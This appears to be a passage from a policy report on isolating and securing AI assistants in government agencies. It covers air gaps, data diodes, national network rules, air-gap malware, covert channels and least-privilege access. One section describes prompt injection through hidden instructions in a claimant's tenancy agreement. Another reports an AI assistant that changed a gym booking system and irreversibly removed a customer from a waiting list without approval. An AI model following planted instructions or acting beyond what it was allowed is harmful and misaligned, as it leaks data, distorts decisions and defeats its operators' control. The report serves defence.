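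An inward diode protects secrecy far better than integrity, because a poisoned document can enter as easily as a genuine one and distort the assistant's answers. An outward diode does the reverse, so it suits logs, which the office could send to an outside monitoring team without giving anyone a way in. Installing one diode in each direction recreates a two-way connection, and an attacker could send instructions in through one and collect files from the other.

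If no cable crosses the boundary, staff have to carry the data across on disk. They first take the disk to a scanning station, a computer that belongs to neither network, where they run several malware scanners and compare each file's digital fingerprint with one the vendor supplied separately. They then copy approved files to a clean disk for use inside. Staff can copy a terabyte of weights to a fast disk in about half an hour, so this method may be quicker than the diode for the new model. It is very slow for the tenancy agreement, because the claimant's two pages have to wait for the next trip.

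With a full air gap, data can enter or leave the system only on a disk that someone carries. The vendor can't push an update overnight, an attacker can't get in with a forged cloud sign-in token, and a support engineer has to come to the building. The office also has to run its own sign-in service and carry in whatever a new model depends on, such as drivers and supporting software. A tenancy agreement can still contain instructions its author hid for the assistant. If they hijacked the assistant, it couldn't email the case files to anyone, but it could still give the caseworker a wrong answer. Determined states have also broken into air-gapped networks.

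Singapore has ranked several of these options by preference. In its *Press Statement on the Government Lifting the Pause on New ICT Systems* (2018), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told operators in 11 critical sectors, including government, to remove all connections to unsecured outside networks. Operators with strong reasons to keep a connection were told to make it one-way, for example with a data diode. They could use a secured two-way gateway only if data had to move in both directions.

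An official can apply this order to each connection separately. The benefits office only has to bring its rulebook in and send its logs out, so diodes would be enough for both. Letters to claimants draw on case files and have to leave the enclave, so they need a gateway or a printer. The vendor's remote maintenance link is a convenience that the office could remove. The office should then review all the connections together, because connections that are each one-way may together form a loop.

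### Encrypted computing on shared hardware

Confidential computing reduces how much an agency that rents machines in a shared data centre has to trust the people who run them. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. Before sending anything, the agency checks the chip's attestation, a signed record of which chip it is and what software it started with. The agency then encrypts its data, such as a tenancy agreement, so that only that chip can open it. The vendor can deliver new model weights in the same way, so in principle neither the cloud company's administrators nor another customer on the same machine can read them.

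This can stand in for dedicated machines when the main worry is a curious operator or another tenant. Thiergart and colleagues describe gaps that make it a weaker substitute against a capable state. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, a recent generation of AI processors, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so a flaw there also exposes the AI chip. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, although a hostile state might well bribe a data-centre technician to carry one out. Current products also lack a defence against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

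Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the customer doesn't have to trust the main processor. They warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so a buyer has to press chip makers for them early.

Even without these gaps, encrypted computing would leave most of the other routes open. Someone with a caseworker's stolen password could still ask the assistant about any family the caseworker can look up. The hidden instruction in the tenancy agreement would still reach the model, since the chip has to decrypt the text to process it. The operator could still switch the machine off. Thiergart and colleagues use the technique as an extra layer inside an air-gapped network. For a benefits office, it could reasonably replace a requirement for physically separate machines, but it can't replace a gateway or an allow-list.

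### The SL5 draft as a design for AI laboratories

The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote for AI laboratories, is the most complete design specifically for isolating an AI system. Its first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and suppliers.

The laboratory trains its models and uses them internally on an air-gapped network. The network may cover several sites joined by encrypted links, as a classified cloud can. All equipment uses cables, and staff remove or disable any wireless parts.

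This network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the most valuable models and only those systems that need to read the weights directly. Only software that staff have tested, signed and listed can run in an enclave, and programmers can't write and try out code there. AI models may write and run research experiments on confined machines elsewhere in the network. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network connection to the others.

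Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Transfers that exceed the limit have to go on encrypted disks, which may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit, leaving each laboratory to calculate its own from the size of its models. To save capacity, they suggest processing results inside the enclave first, for instance by sending out only the model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning.

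Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If a spy finds a flaw in one device, the other still protects the traffic. This follows a "Rule of Two" that the US National Security Agency (NSA) applies to commercial products protecting classified data. Thiergart and colleagues still list it as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand a hostile state, even with several encryptors.

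Incoming data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for poisoned training data and hidden instructions, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so they want laboratories to record which version of the detector screened each item. Staff can then scan old material again when the detectors improve. An agency could cheaply keep the same records.

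Other parts of the design would protect the wrong thing in a benefits office. A laboratory's greatest secret is a very large file that seldom needs to leave the building, but the office holds many thousands of small secret files, and its staff send details from them to claimants, landlords and banks every day. The office should therefore build its inner enclave around the case files and the retrieval store. The model belongs inside only because it has to read them. The office also has to accept claims from the public, whereas the SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts.

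Some of the requirements would be easier for a government agency to meet than for a laboratory. The draft's five tiers of staff vetting are a private approximation of government security clearances, which defence and intelligence agencies already have. Agencies can also use encryptors that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than the one in the draft. An agency that only runs finished models can also leave out the area for experiments, which removes much of the network's complexity.

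### What a bandwidth cap protects

The time it takes to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 93 days to leave the enclave at 1 megabit per second and about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Ten megabytes of secret text, or 80 million bits, would take only 80 seconds to copy out at the slower speed.

| What a thief copies | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
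|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes of plain text | 80 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| A small model of 16 gigabytes | 36 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| A large model of 1 terabyte | 93 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

Ten megabytes of plain text is about 1.7 million words, enough for 4,000 words of notes on each of 400 families. A cap on outbound data that would delay the theft of a large model for three months would therefore still let a thief copy all of the office's notes within a few minutes.

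A slower cap would soon stop people working. To make ten megabytes of text take 93 days to send, the office would have to limit the link to 10 bits per second, a little over one letter a second. A single 300-word answer would then take 24 minutes to reach a caseworker outside the enclave. At 1 megabit per second, the same link could carry more than 60 such answers every second. The cap works for weights because they are far larger than the answers people need, whereas case files are close in size to those answers. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and say that a laboratory whose models are not much larger than its outputs needs other controls.

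Even for weights, the 93 days is an upper estimate. A thief who stored each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would lose some quality but cut the file to a quarter of its size and finish in about 23 days. The delay is useful only if someone notices the copying before it ends. A thief using the whole link would slow everyone's answers and probably draw complaints. Using a tenth of it would be less noticeable, but copying the full file would take two and a half years.

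An agency that holds a vendor's unreleased model should therefore consider a cap, and the vendor may insist on one. An agency worried about its documents benefits more from controlling who can open them and what may pass through the gateway.

### Singapore's separate browsing computers

Three Asian governments have required official networks to be separated from the internet, and all three later loosened the rule without abandoning it. Singapore announced its rule, which affected about 100,000 public service computers, in June 2016. The rule was meant to stop leaks from work email and shared documents, according to The Jakarta Post's *Singapore public servants' computers to have no internet access next year* (2016). Trials had begun that April at the agency leading the change. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong said the country had faced very determined attacks and called the move "absolutely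 necessary", as Yong and Tham (2016) reported in *PM Lee Hsien Loong*. Lee accepted that it would cause some inconvenience, since officials would have to browse on separate computers or their own phones.

Some Singaporeans called the plan to cut public servants' internet access an "Internet ban" and feared that it would undermine the government's Smart Nation programme to improve the country's connectivity, according to Global Voices' *Singapore Plans to Pull the Plug on Internet Access for Public Servants* (2016). GovTech, the government's technology agency, now agrees with part of the criticism. Its *Secure Internet Surfing* describes the separation as a last resort, taken when no mature product could keep government data safe, and acknowledges that it impeded productivity.

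From 2 November 2020, most of Singapore's 146,000 public servants could browse from their work laptops again, according to The Straits Times' *Most S'pore public servants will have secure Internet access* (2020). Web pages now load in an isolated container, away from the laptop. When an official downloads a file, another tool isolates possible malware and passes on only clean content. Officials can ask to add sites to the approved list. The government has replaced a separate browsing device with controls on the connection, although its 2018 order of preference still ranks removing a connection above guarding it.

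More than half of Singapore's 150,000 public officers use the government's chatbot, Pair, and a registry to track AI agents is in development, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026). After a state-sponsored group attacked the country's four main telecoms companies, the head of the Cyber Security Agency, Gwenda Fong, said that defenders must assume attackers are already inside. This change in strategy includes automated tests of about 2,000 government systems, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore shifts cyber strategy after UNC3886 attacks, deploys AI security tools* (2026).

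### Japan's three layers

Japan's local governments divided their systems into three layers at the internal affairs ministry's request, after a 2015 data leak at the Japan Pension Service. The innermost layer handles records tied to residents' national ID numbers, including social security and local tax. The middle layer connects to a closed network shared by government bodies, and the outer one connects to the internet. Municipalities send their internet traffic through a shared security service run with their prefecture, where small towns get better specialists to monitor it than they could hire themselves.

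The tenancy agreement would enter through the outer layer. The ministry permits three ways to cross from there to the middle layer. Staff can transfer only the plain text of an email, view the document as a picture of a remote screen, or bring in a file after cleaning it. The innermost layer has no general connection to the other two, and its computers must block staff from copying data to USB sticks. A benefits assistant that reads claimants' records would belong in this layer, the furthest from commercial AI services. The guideline also bars municipalities, in principle, from putting non-public information into cloud services that offer everyone the same standard terms, a rule that would cover most consumer chatbots.

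The ministry's guideline now allows four arrangements for the outer and middle layers.

| Model | Where staff do most of their work | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| α | In the middle layer, cut off from the internet | Only cleaned or screen-only transfers from outside |
| α′ (added in 2024) | In the middle layer, with direct links to certain cloud services such as video meetings | Thorough security measures and an outside audit |
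| β (added in 2020) | In the outer layer | Monitoring of each computer, an emergency response team and an outside audit |
| β′ (added in 2020) | In the outer layer, along with systems such as accounting and document management | As for β, plus access rules for each set of data and continuous monitoring |

Most municipalities still use α. The newer arrangements make work easier but require more skilled staff, so a small town may keep the stricter separation because it lacks the staff to run a looser one safely. Strict separation is also expensive. Local governments told Japan's Digital Agency that they pay to connect to several networks and maintain each of them, according to the agency's summary of their comments, *「国・地方のネットワークの将来像及び実現シナリオに関する検討会」報告書に対する意見照会の概要* (デジタル庁, 2024).

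The government hopes to move towards "zero trust" by around 2030. A zero-trust system checks every request, even those from inside the network. The minutes of the ministry's expert panel in June 2026, *地方公共団体における情報セキュリティポリシーに関するガイドラインの改定等に係る検討会（第22回）議事概要* (総務省, 2026), record members' worries about growing IT budgets, a shortage of specialists and the extra work of managing every device. One member objected that people had come to treat zero trust as the only right answer. Another said that offering several models had led some municipalities to think that any of them would do.

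The Digital Agency replied that it would not force everyone to move at once and that municipalities could add the new checks while keeping their existing boundaries. This is the sounder course for a town with few technical staff, which would otherwise remove a barrier before anyone could operate the replacement. The panel also approved a risk assessment of ways to exchange data without removable media. Two months later, the government said in draft guidelines for critical infrastructure that closed networks "are not necessarily safe" (quoted in Jiji Press, *Japan Shows Steps to Protect Infrastructure from Cyberattacks*, 2026).

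### South Korea's move to grading data

South Korea required public bodies to keep their work networks separate from the internet for 19 years, regardless of the data they held, Seulgi Son reported in the technology news outlet Digital Today. The rule kept generative AI and outside cloud software off those networks. The National Intelligence Service, which sets the policy, published guidelines for a replacement on 30 September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily. The replacement, the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), sorts data into three grades and sets the controls for each.

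Classified data still requires strict physical isolation. Agencies may connect sensitive data, including ordinary internal administrative data, to private clouds if they apply verified security controls, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide. Open data has the lightest rules. A Digital Today article featuring a security company executive reported an expectation that open data could make up more than 80% of the data at agencies that serve the public. That figure may be generous, because such companies stand to sell products for the new system.

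The change would matter most for the benefits office's rulebook, which is presumably open and could go to a commercial model straight away. The office's case files would be at least sensitive, and an assistant that uses both would have to meet the rules for the case files. Grading therefore gives a system that mixes data less freedom than the 80% figure suggests.

Grading also means that a labelling mistake can expose data. A clerk who wrongly marks a medical report as open could send it to an outside AI service, whereas the old rule kept even misfiled reports on a separated network. Agencies need to check their labels regularly and consider whether many harmless records would become sensitive when a model can search them all together.

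The framework is not mandatory, and many institutions have held back. The government is offering them incentives, and in June 2026 it chose six consortia of public institutions and security firms to support adoption, according to SBS's *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* (2026). The national guidelines that introduced the framework in May also call for security to receive at least 15% of IT budgets and 10% of IT staff, Digital Today reported. An agency that opens its network therefore takes on permanently higher security costs, and one that can't afford them has good reason to keep its network separated.

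## Testing what an air gap does not stop

Staff still have to carry files across an air gap, and several states have used those staff and their disks to get in. In other cases, officials believed a network was isolated when it still had a connection that an intruder could use.

### Malware that crossed on USB drives

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware on it, Agent.BTZ, spread to classified networks that the Pentagon keeps apart from the internet. Analysts found it that October, when it tried to contact its makers from one of those networks. Cleaning it up took about 14 months. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the case in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency, though he did not say how long the malware had been there. The Pentagon responded by banning removable flash drives on its computers,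 according to *Mind The Gap*, a Ben-Gurion University survey of air-gap attacks (Guri, 2024).

A Belarusian security company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, about a year after the malware reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges until many of them failed, while showing the operators normal readings. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers could not count on a connection to the plant, so they built every instruction for the sabotage into the malware. A state can therefore corrupt a system without an outbound connection if it doesn't need to take anything from it.

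Spies need a way to get data out of an isolated network, and a USB drive carried back and forth provides one. *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes attacks on a government organisation in the European Union by GoldenJackal, a hacking group that spies on governments and diplomats. The group had used an earlier set of tools against a South Asian embassy in Belarus, where ESET detected them in August 2019 and again in July 2021.

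At the embassy, the group first compromised a computer with internet access, though ESET doesn't know how. When a worker plugged in a USB drive, the malware hid a copy of itself on it, probably disguised as one of the worker's own folders. The worker then plugged the drive into an isolated computer and opened the disguised copy. The drive carried a description of that computer back to the attackers, and on its next trip it brought in programs they had chosen for the machine, which ran without anyone having to click on anything.

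ESET noticed the European campaign in May 2022, the first month of activity in its records, but the attacks continued until March 2024. ESET published its account of both campaigns in October 2024, five years after the first embassy attack. It could not link the group to a state, though one expression in the code suggests that its programmers may speak Russian.

North Korea has similar tools. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a North Korean state-backed group. The malware uses a USB drive to carry commands to air-gapped machines and bring stolen files back. A second tool infects more machines by replacing the files on a drive with shortcuts of the same names. Park names no organisation that the group breached, so the campaign is better evidence of what the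 group can attempt than of successful breaches.

The broadest evidence comes from ESET (2021), which compared all 17 publicly known malware toolsets built to attack air-gapped networks, some made 15 years apart. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap and attacked Windows computers. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running programs from a newly inserted drive. About half could only carry data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what to steal. In a few cases the attackers seem to have had a helper on site who prepared or carried the drives.

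An office can therefore stop most known methods by controlling its USB ports and keeping Windows up to date. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files in the decade before the review. But an isolated office gets those fixes only when someone carries them in.

The 17 toolsets are only the ones that somebody found. Security companies discover new malware largely through reports that their products send back, and isolated machines send none. ESET says this delays discovery, and several of the toolsets were in use for many years before anyone exposed them. For the same reason, the absence of Linux malware from the list offers little reassurance to an agency whose AI models run on Linux servers, as most do.

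### Networks that still had a way in

South Korean officials work on a network that long-standing government policy kept separate from the internet. That network includes Onnara, the platform on which they write, approve and store official documents. In mid-July 2025 the National Intelligence Service told the interior ministry that someone had opened Onnara from an outside computer on the internet, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Signs of Onnara System Hacking Detected in July*. The intruders had come in through the government's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets officials work from home.

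The intruders got in through the VPN, which crossed the boundary by design, so they didn't need a USB drive. To use it, they needed officials' digital certificates, which are files that prove who is signing in, and the passwords that protect them. The ministry presumes that careless users let the certificates leak from computers connected to the internet. According to the newspaper editorial *E-government holes*, the intelligence service concluded that the access lasted from September 2022 to July 2025.

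The public learned of the attack on 8 August 2025, when the US hacking magazine Phrack published an account by hackers who had broken into the attacker's own computer. The Diplomat (2025) reported that the material included the full source code of the foreign ministry's email platform and thousands of government certificates. According to Lokmat Times, the ministry said the intruders had probably targeted the certificates of 650 officials, most of which had expired. The two figures may cover different things. *State agencies plagued by hacking attacks* reports that Phrack's account blamed Kimsuky, a North Korean group, with possible Chinese involvement. The attribution is still in dispute.

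From 4 August the ministry required a phone check as well as a certificate for remote work, and it plans to move officials to biometric sign-in. These are sensible repairs to the VPN, but they also show how much the network's protection had depended on a single sign-in check. The benefits office would lose its air gap if it let even one supervisor reach the assistant from home.

In June 2026 the incident response company Sygnia described an even longer intrusion, Operation Highland, in which a Chinese espionage group it calls Velvet Ant spied on a network segment with no direct internet access. The oldest traces dated from 2016. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* compares this with the security company Mandiant's median of 122 days to discover an espionage intrusion. Velvet Ant's intrusion lasted about 30 times as long.

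The group first took over a public web server. It then used that server to pass commands to an internal server, which could open sessions on machines inside the isolated segment. Because the segment accepted sessions from a neighboring server, it was at best an enclave, although Centrum.cz calls it air-gapped. Each link probably looked harmless to whoever approved it, since no single machine connected the internet to the innermost servers.

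Once inside, the group altered the software that checks passwords on the Linux servers. The Hacker News (2026) explains that resetting passwords and closing sessions therefore did little, because the attackers controlled the software that checked the new passwords. Isolation made the repair harder because most of the affected servers could not download clean software. A wrong replacement could also have locked out the legitimate administrators. SecurityBrief UK reports that Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the recovery before touching the real machines. An office with an isolated system should therefore keep verified clean copies of its software inside the isolated network.

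Separation that exists only in software can also fail. Sygnia reported in July 2025 that another China-linked group, Fire Ant, had attacked virtualisation software, which runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. The group then reached systems that their owners had considered isolated. If the benefits office keeps its public upload site and its case files on separate virtual computers on the same server, an intruder who controls that server can reach both.

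### Leaks by sound, light, heat and radio

Malware that has already entered an isolated computer can also send data out without a drive. It varies the computer's heat, sound or other emissions, and a nearby receiver records the changes as ones and zeros. Mordechai Guri's laboratory at Ben-Gurion University has demonstrated many of these methods, including signals from screen brightness, cooling fans and keyboard lights. According to Guri, keyboard lights can send hundreds of bits per second to a suitable optical sensor.

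*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists the rates researchers have reported for such channels and adds a new channel, which switches the power or state of USB devices on and off. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) uses inaudible sound to send data from a computer's speaker to a smartwatch at up to 50 bits per second, over distances of more than six metres. The table shows how long each channel would take to send the letter and the notes at its highest reported rate, with no errors or interruptions. The letter is two pages of plain text, about 4,000 characters, and the notes are the ten megabytes on 400 families from the earlier example.

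| Signal and receiver | Highest rate | A 256-bit key | Two-page letter | Notes on 400 families | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, to a sensor in the next computer | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 5.5 months | 1,100 years | 114 million years |
| USB power control, to someone watching a mouse | 1 bit a second | 4 minutes | 9 hours | 2.5 years | 250,000 years |
| Inaudible sound, to a smartwatch | 50 bits a second | 5 seconds | 11 minutes | 19 days | 5,000 years |
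| Radio from a USB connection, to a radio receiver | 640 bits a second | 0.4 seconds | 50 seconds | 35 hours | 400 years |
| Current in the mains wiring, to a sensor on the line | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 32 seconds | 22 hours | 250 years |

None of these channels could carry a large model out in a useful time, and even a small one of 16 gigabytes would take four years at the fastest rate. They could, however, carry out a letter, a password or the key to an encrypted disk. The key matters to anyone who moves model weights on encrypted disks, because a thief who has copied such a disk needs only the key to read the weights.

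The laboratory attacks depend on demanding conditions. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker already has administrator rights on the isolated computer. Their radio method worked with the antenna touching the USB cable, and their phone method can make the charging symbol appear and disappear where the phone's owner can see it. The smartwatch method requires the attacker to infect both the computer and a watch worn by someone sitting near it.

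ESET found no actual or suspected use of such channels in any of the 17 toolsets. It mentions alleged sightings elsewhere, but none that researchers had analysed in a peer-reviewed publication. The GoldenJackal and North Korean tools that came to light later also used USB drives. An attacker who can get gigabytes out on a drive has little reason to send a few bits a second through a wall. The slower channels become more attractive if an office stops drives from leaving.

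Cheap precautions, such as removing speakers and keeping phones and watches out of the room, are enough for most offices. Guri warns that equipment for detecting stray signals raises many false alarms, and that some magnetic signals pass through metal enclosures that block radio. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for the machines that hold an AI laboratory's most valuable models, but a benefits office would do better to spend the money on securing its USB ports.

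### Hidden instructions inside the gap

A prompt injection needs no network connection. If a claimant's tenancy agreement contains hidden instructions for the assistant, staff who scan the file will find no malware, because the instructions are text and not a program. They will then carry the file in on a disk. When the caseworker asks about the claim, the assistant will read the instructions as it would on a connected network.

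An air gap prevents a leak like EchoLeak, but an instruction in a claimant's document could still make the assistant leave out another document that contradicts the claim. If the office puts the claimant's document in its retrieval store, the assistant may read the instruction again whenever a search returns that document, including in searches by staff who have never heard of the claimant. In an intelligence agency, a planted report could lead the assistant to play down other reports on the same subject.

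An assistant with tools can do more damage than one without them, because the air gap doesn't change what the assistant is allowed to do inside the isolated network. If it can write to the payments database, an attacker can use a hidden instruction to try to make it alter a payment. The instruction could also make it run the attacker's program on the office's own machines, or copy files in bulk to a shared folder that far more people can open.

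This movement between compartments needs particular care because one assistant often serves people with different permissions. A fraud investigator's question brings confidential notes into the model's input, and another document could contain an instruction to repeat them in an ordinary case summary. The notes could then leave the office in a printed letter to a claimant, even if every cable and drive is under control. A caseworker would probably notice another family's address in the letter, but might miss a detail worked into an ordinary sentence.

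The attacker is at a disadvantage, because they can't see whether the instruction worked and may not know what tools the assistant has or how the office has set it up. The US AI Safety Institute's researchers could see the results of their hijacking tests, so their success rates probably overstate how often a blind attempt would work. But an attacker can practise outside the gap if the office uses a model that anyone can rent or download. An attacker who wants the assistant to give false answers doesn't need a reply, just as the makers of Stuxnet didn't.

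Screening incoming documents is an imperfect defence. Thiergart and colleagues warn that linked attacks on software and training data could do more harm. A benefits office can reduce the danger further by not letting the assistant change payments and by having people check its letters.

A hijacked assistant could also help ordinary malware. The one-way toolsets in ESET's review stole files that matched a pattern fixed in advance, such as a file type. With the office's assistant under its control, malware could search by meaning and pick out the few dozen most damaging lines. Even the smartwatch channel could carry those lines in minutes. This is an inference from the assistant's purpose, and no published case describes it.

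### Which routes an air gap closes

The table below returns to the six routes into the benefits office and adds the disks that an air gap makes necessary.

| Route | Effect of an air gap | What the office still has to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | Narrowed | A tampered update or backdoored model that staff carry in themselves |
| Sign-in service | Closed, for the cloud provider's service | Tampering with the office's own sign-in server, as in Operation Highland |
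| Caseworker's account | Narrowed | Someone inside the building, or malware already on the network, using her password |
| Office-run servers | Narrowed | Old flaws that malware on a disk can exploit, because fixes arrive late |
| Remote maintenance | Closed, if the office removes the link | The visiting engineer's laptop |
| Content the assistant reads | Untouched as a way in, though nothing can leave over the internet | False answers, misused tools and leaks into letters or shared files |
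| Disks that staff carry | Widened | Malware that travels in and stolen files that travel out |

An air gap protects best against remote attackers who want a continuing connection, and least against hidden instructions. It is therefore the wrong protection for an office that mainly fears manipulated decisions.

### Checking that the gap is real

An auditor can begin by trying to reach the internet from every machine inside the air gap. GoldenJackal's malware ran this test every 15 minutes to find out whether its host was isolated. A successful connection shows that the machine is not isolated, but a failed attempt is not enough to prove isolation, since the inner servers in Operation Highland also had no direct route out.

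The auditor should therefore start at the model server and list every machine that can open a session on it, then every machine that can open a session on those, and so on. In a real air gap the list ends inside the network. If it reaches a web server, a backup service or a home-working VPN, the network is connected, even if its diagram shows an air gap. Telephone and internet bills are a useful cross-check, because an office may still be paying for a line that nobody remembers.

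CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* examines an attack that affected more than 30 points where renewable energy sites join the Polish grid. At each compromised wind farm substation, one device served as both the firewall and the remote access gateway. A network diagram that labels such a device "firewall" may not show the remote access, so an auditor also needs to see the device's settings.

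Many laptops, printers and server boards come with wireless radios, and malware with administrator rights may be able to turn a disabled radio back on. The auditor should therefore open a sample of machines to check that staff have removed the radios, and ask where visitors leave their phones and watches. Choi and colleagues recommend monitoring changes in the power and state of USB devices as possible signs of an attack. An office can make that easier by banning phone charging on its computers, since any phone in the logs then needs an explanation.

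Maintenance laptops are easy to miss because they are connected for only an hour at a time. An engineer who reads email on a laptop in the morning and plugs it into the isolated network in the afternoon has bridged the air gap, as the embassy worker did with the USB drive. For each of the last few visits, the auditor can ask which computer the engineer used and where it had been since the previous visit. The safest answer is a laptop that belongs to the office and never leaves the room.

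The office's register of disks should match the computers' records. Windows keeps traces of the USB devices connected to a computer, including many serial numbers, which an auditor can compare with the register. A serial number missing from the register means that somebody made a transfer outside the procedure. One that appears on both isolated and connected computers means that a drive has moved between them. The embassy malware installed its programs only from drives that had done so.

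An office can break that pattern by keeping every incoming disk inside or destroying it after one trip. Outgoing files then need a separate stock of blank disks. Before each disk leaves, somebody has to list everything on it, including hidden folders, where both GoldenJackal and the North Korean group put their files. Keeping or destroying incoming disks would not have stopped Stuxnet, because sabotage needs only one trip inwards.

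The intruders in Operation Highland encrypted their own records and falsified the dates on files, so an auditor shouldn't rely only on logs stored on the servers being audited. A second copy, on a machine that the servers' administrators cannot alter, gives the auditor something to compare them with. The office also has to assign someone to read the logs, because no security company receives alerts from the isolated machines.

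An AI system should also be tested for whether it follows instructions hidden in documents. The auditor can submit a fictitious claim with a harmless hidden instruction, such as one to include an unusual word in the summary, and follow the document through scanning, transfer and retrieval. If the word appears on the caseworker's screen, the office should change how it cleans incoming documents, for instance by converting them to images. It should then repeat the test with different wording, and again each time it installs a new version of the model.

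## Limiting what each user and software agent can reach

Hidden instructions work inside an air gap too, so the office also has to limit what the assistant may open or alter. The usual way is least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Offices have long applied this principle to staff, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent because the assistant carries out a caseworker's orders, and the two may have different access rights.

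### How an assistant gets around access control

Ordinary access control checks the identity of whoever makes a request. If a trainee tries to open her neighbour's file, the case database checks the trainee's account and refuses. But the supplier may have connected the assistant to that database through a single account that can open every file, because this was quicker than copying over every employee's permissions. When the trainee asks the assistant about her neighbour, the database checks the assistant's account instead of hers and releases the information, even though every part of the system is working as designed.

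Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning that a trusted program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. A claimant exploits the same weakness by hiding an instruction in a tenancy agreement to obtain another family's file, which the claimant has no right to see.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which they released on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. These actions look like a trusted agent's normal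 work in the logs, so nobody investigates for some time.

The office can avoid this by working out the assistant's access afresh for each request, as the overlap of three sets:

access = what the person may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

Suppose the office has 50 caseworkers, each responsible for 400 families. If the assistant uses one shared account, a hijacked session can reach the records of all 20,000 families. Limiting the assistant to the signed-in caseworker's access rights cuts this to 400, and limiting it to the claim she is working on cuts it to one.

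### Least privilege in the benefits office

Each caseworker first signs in with her own account and a second check, such as a prompt on her phone. The system then attaches her identity to every request the assistant makes for her. An assistant hijacked by a hidden instruction can therefore reach only the records of the families she handles.

The assistant also needs its own identity. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not on it. Administrators can then tell from the logs whether the caseworker or the assistant opened a file. If the assistant misbehaves, they can cancel its keys while staff continue the work by hand. The agencies also advise using keys that expire when a job ends. A stolen key that lasts ten minutes is far less useful to a thief than one that the supplier created two years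 ago and never changed.

The retrieval step should fetch only documents that the person asking may see. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, contractor Ron Wilcom warns that without such limits, an analyst who never sees a forbidden document may still receive a summary that leaks its contents. Retrieval systems usually cut documents into short passages, so Wilcom wants every passage to carry the access rules of its source. The search software must apply these rules before any text reaches the model, because even a hijacked model cannot reveal a passage it never received. Telling the model to keep passages secret is a poor substitute, because a hidden instruction may override the request.

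Wilcom prefers one index with strict filtering to a separate store for each group of documents, since separate stores duplicate data and lose context. But a single faulty filter could expose the whole index. The office could reasonably keep a few records that would be especially dangerous to expose, such as the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, in a store that the assistant can't search. It also has to update the access rules promptly. If a case moves to another caseworker on Monday, the previous one should lose access to its passages the same day.

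Next, the office grants tools for each task. To answer the housing question, the assistant needs to read one claim and draft a letter, but it doesn't need a tool that changes payments. The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. An agent that could only install patches could not have changed the logs. Restricting tools also limits the damage when retrieval fails. If a faulty filter brings up another family's file, an assistant that can't send messages can only show it to a caseworker, who has a duty of confidentiality.

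Some actions need a person's approval because nobody can fully undo them. In August 2026 an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse that step, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The user had wanted a place in a class and had approved neither action. In the benefits office, stopping a payment also needs a person's approval. The office can pay the arrears later, but by then the family may have missed its rent.

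The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The approval screen should show the exact change, such as the old and new bank account numbers, using data from the payments system, because a hijacked assistant that writes the summary can describe a fraudulent change as a routine correction. The office should require approval for only a few kinds of action. At one minute each, 100 approvals a day would take a caseworker an hour and 40 minutes, and the caseworker would probably start to click through them.

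Neither users nor agents should be able to edit the logs. The agencies recommend running agents in enclaves that have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. Wilcom proposes that each entry record who asked what, which model ran, which documents it retrieved and which filters applied. If every other limit fails, the office can use such a log to work out which families to warn. Agents produce very large logs with much repetition, so the office has to decide in advance which events someone will review.

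### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

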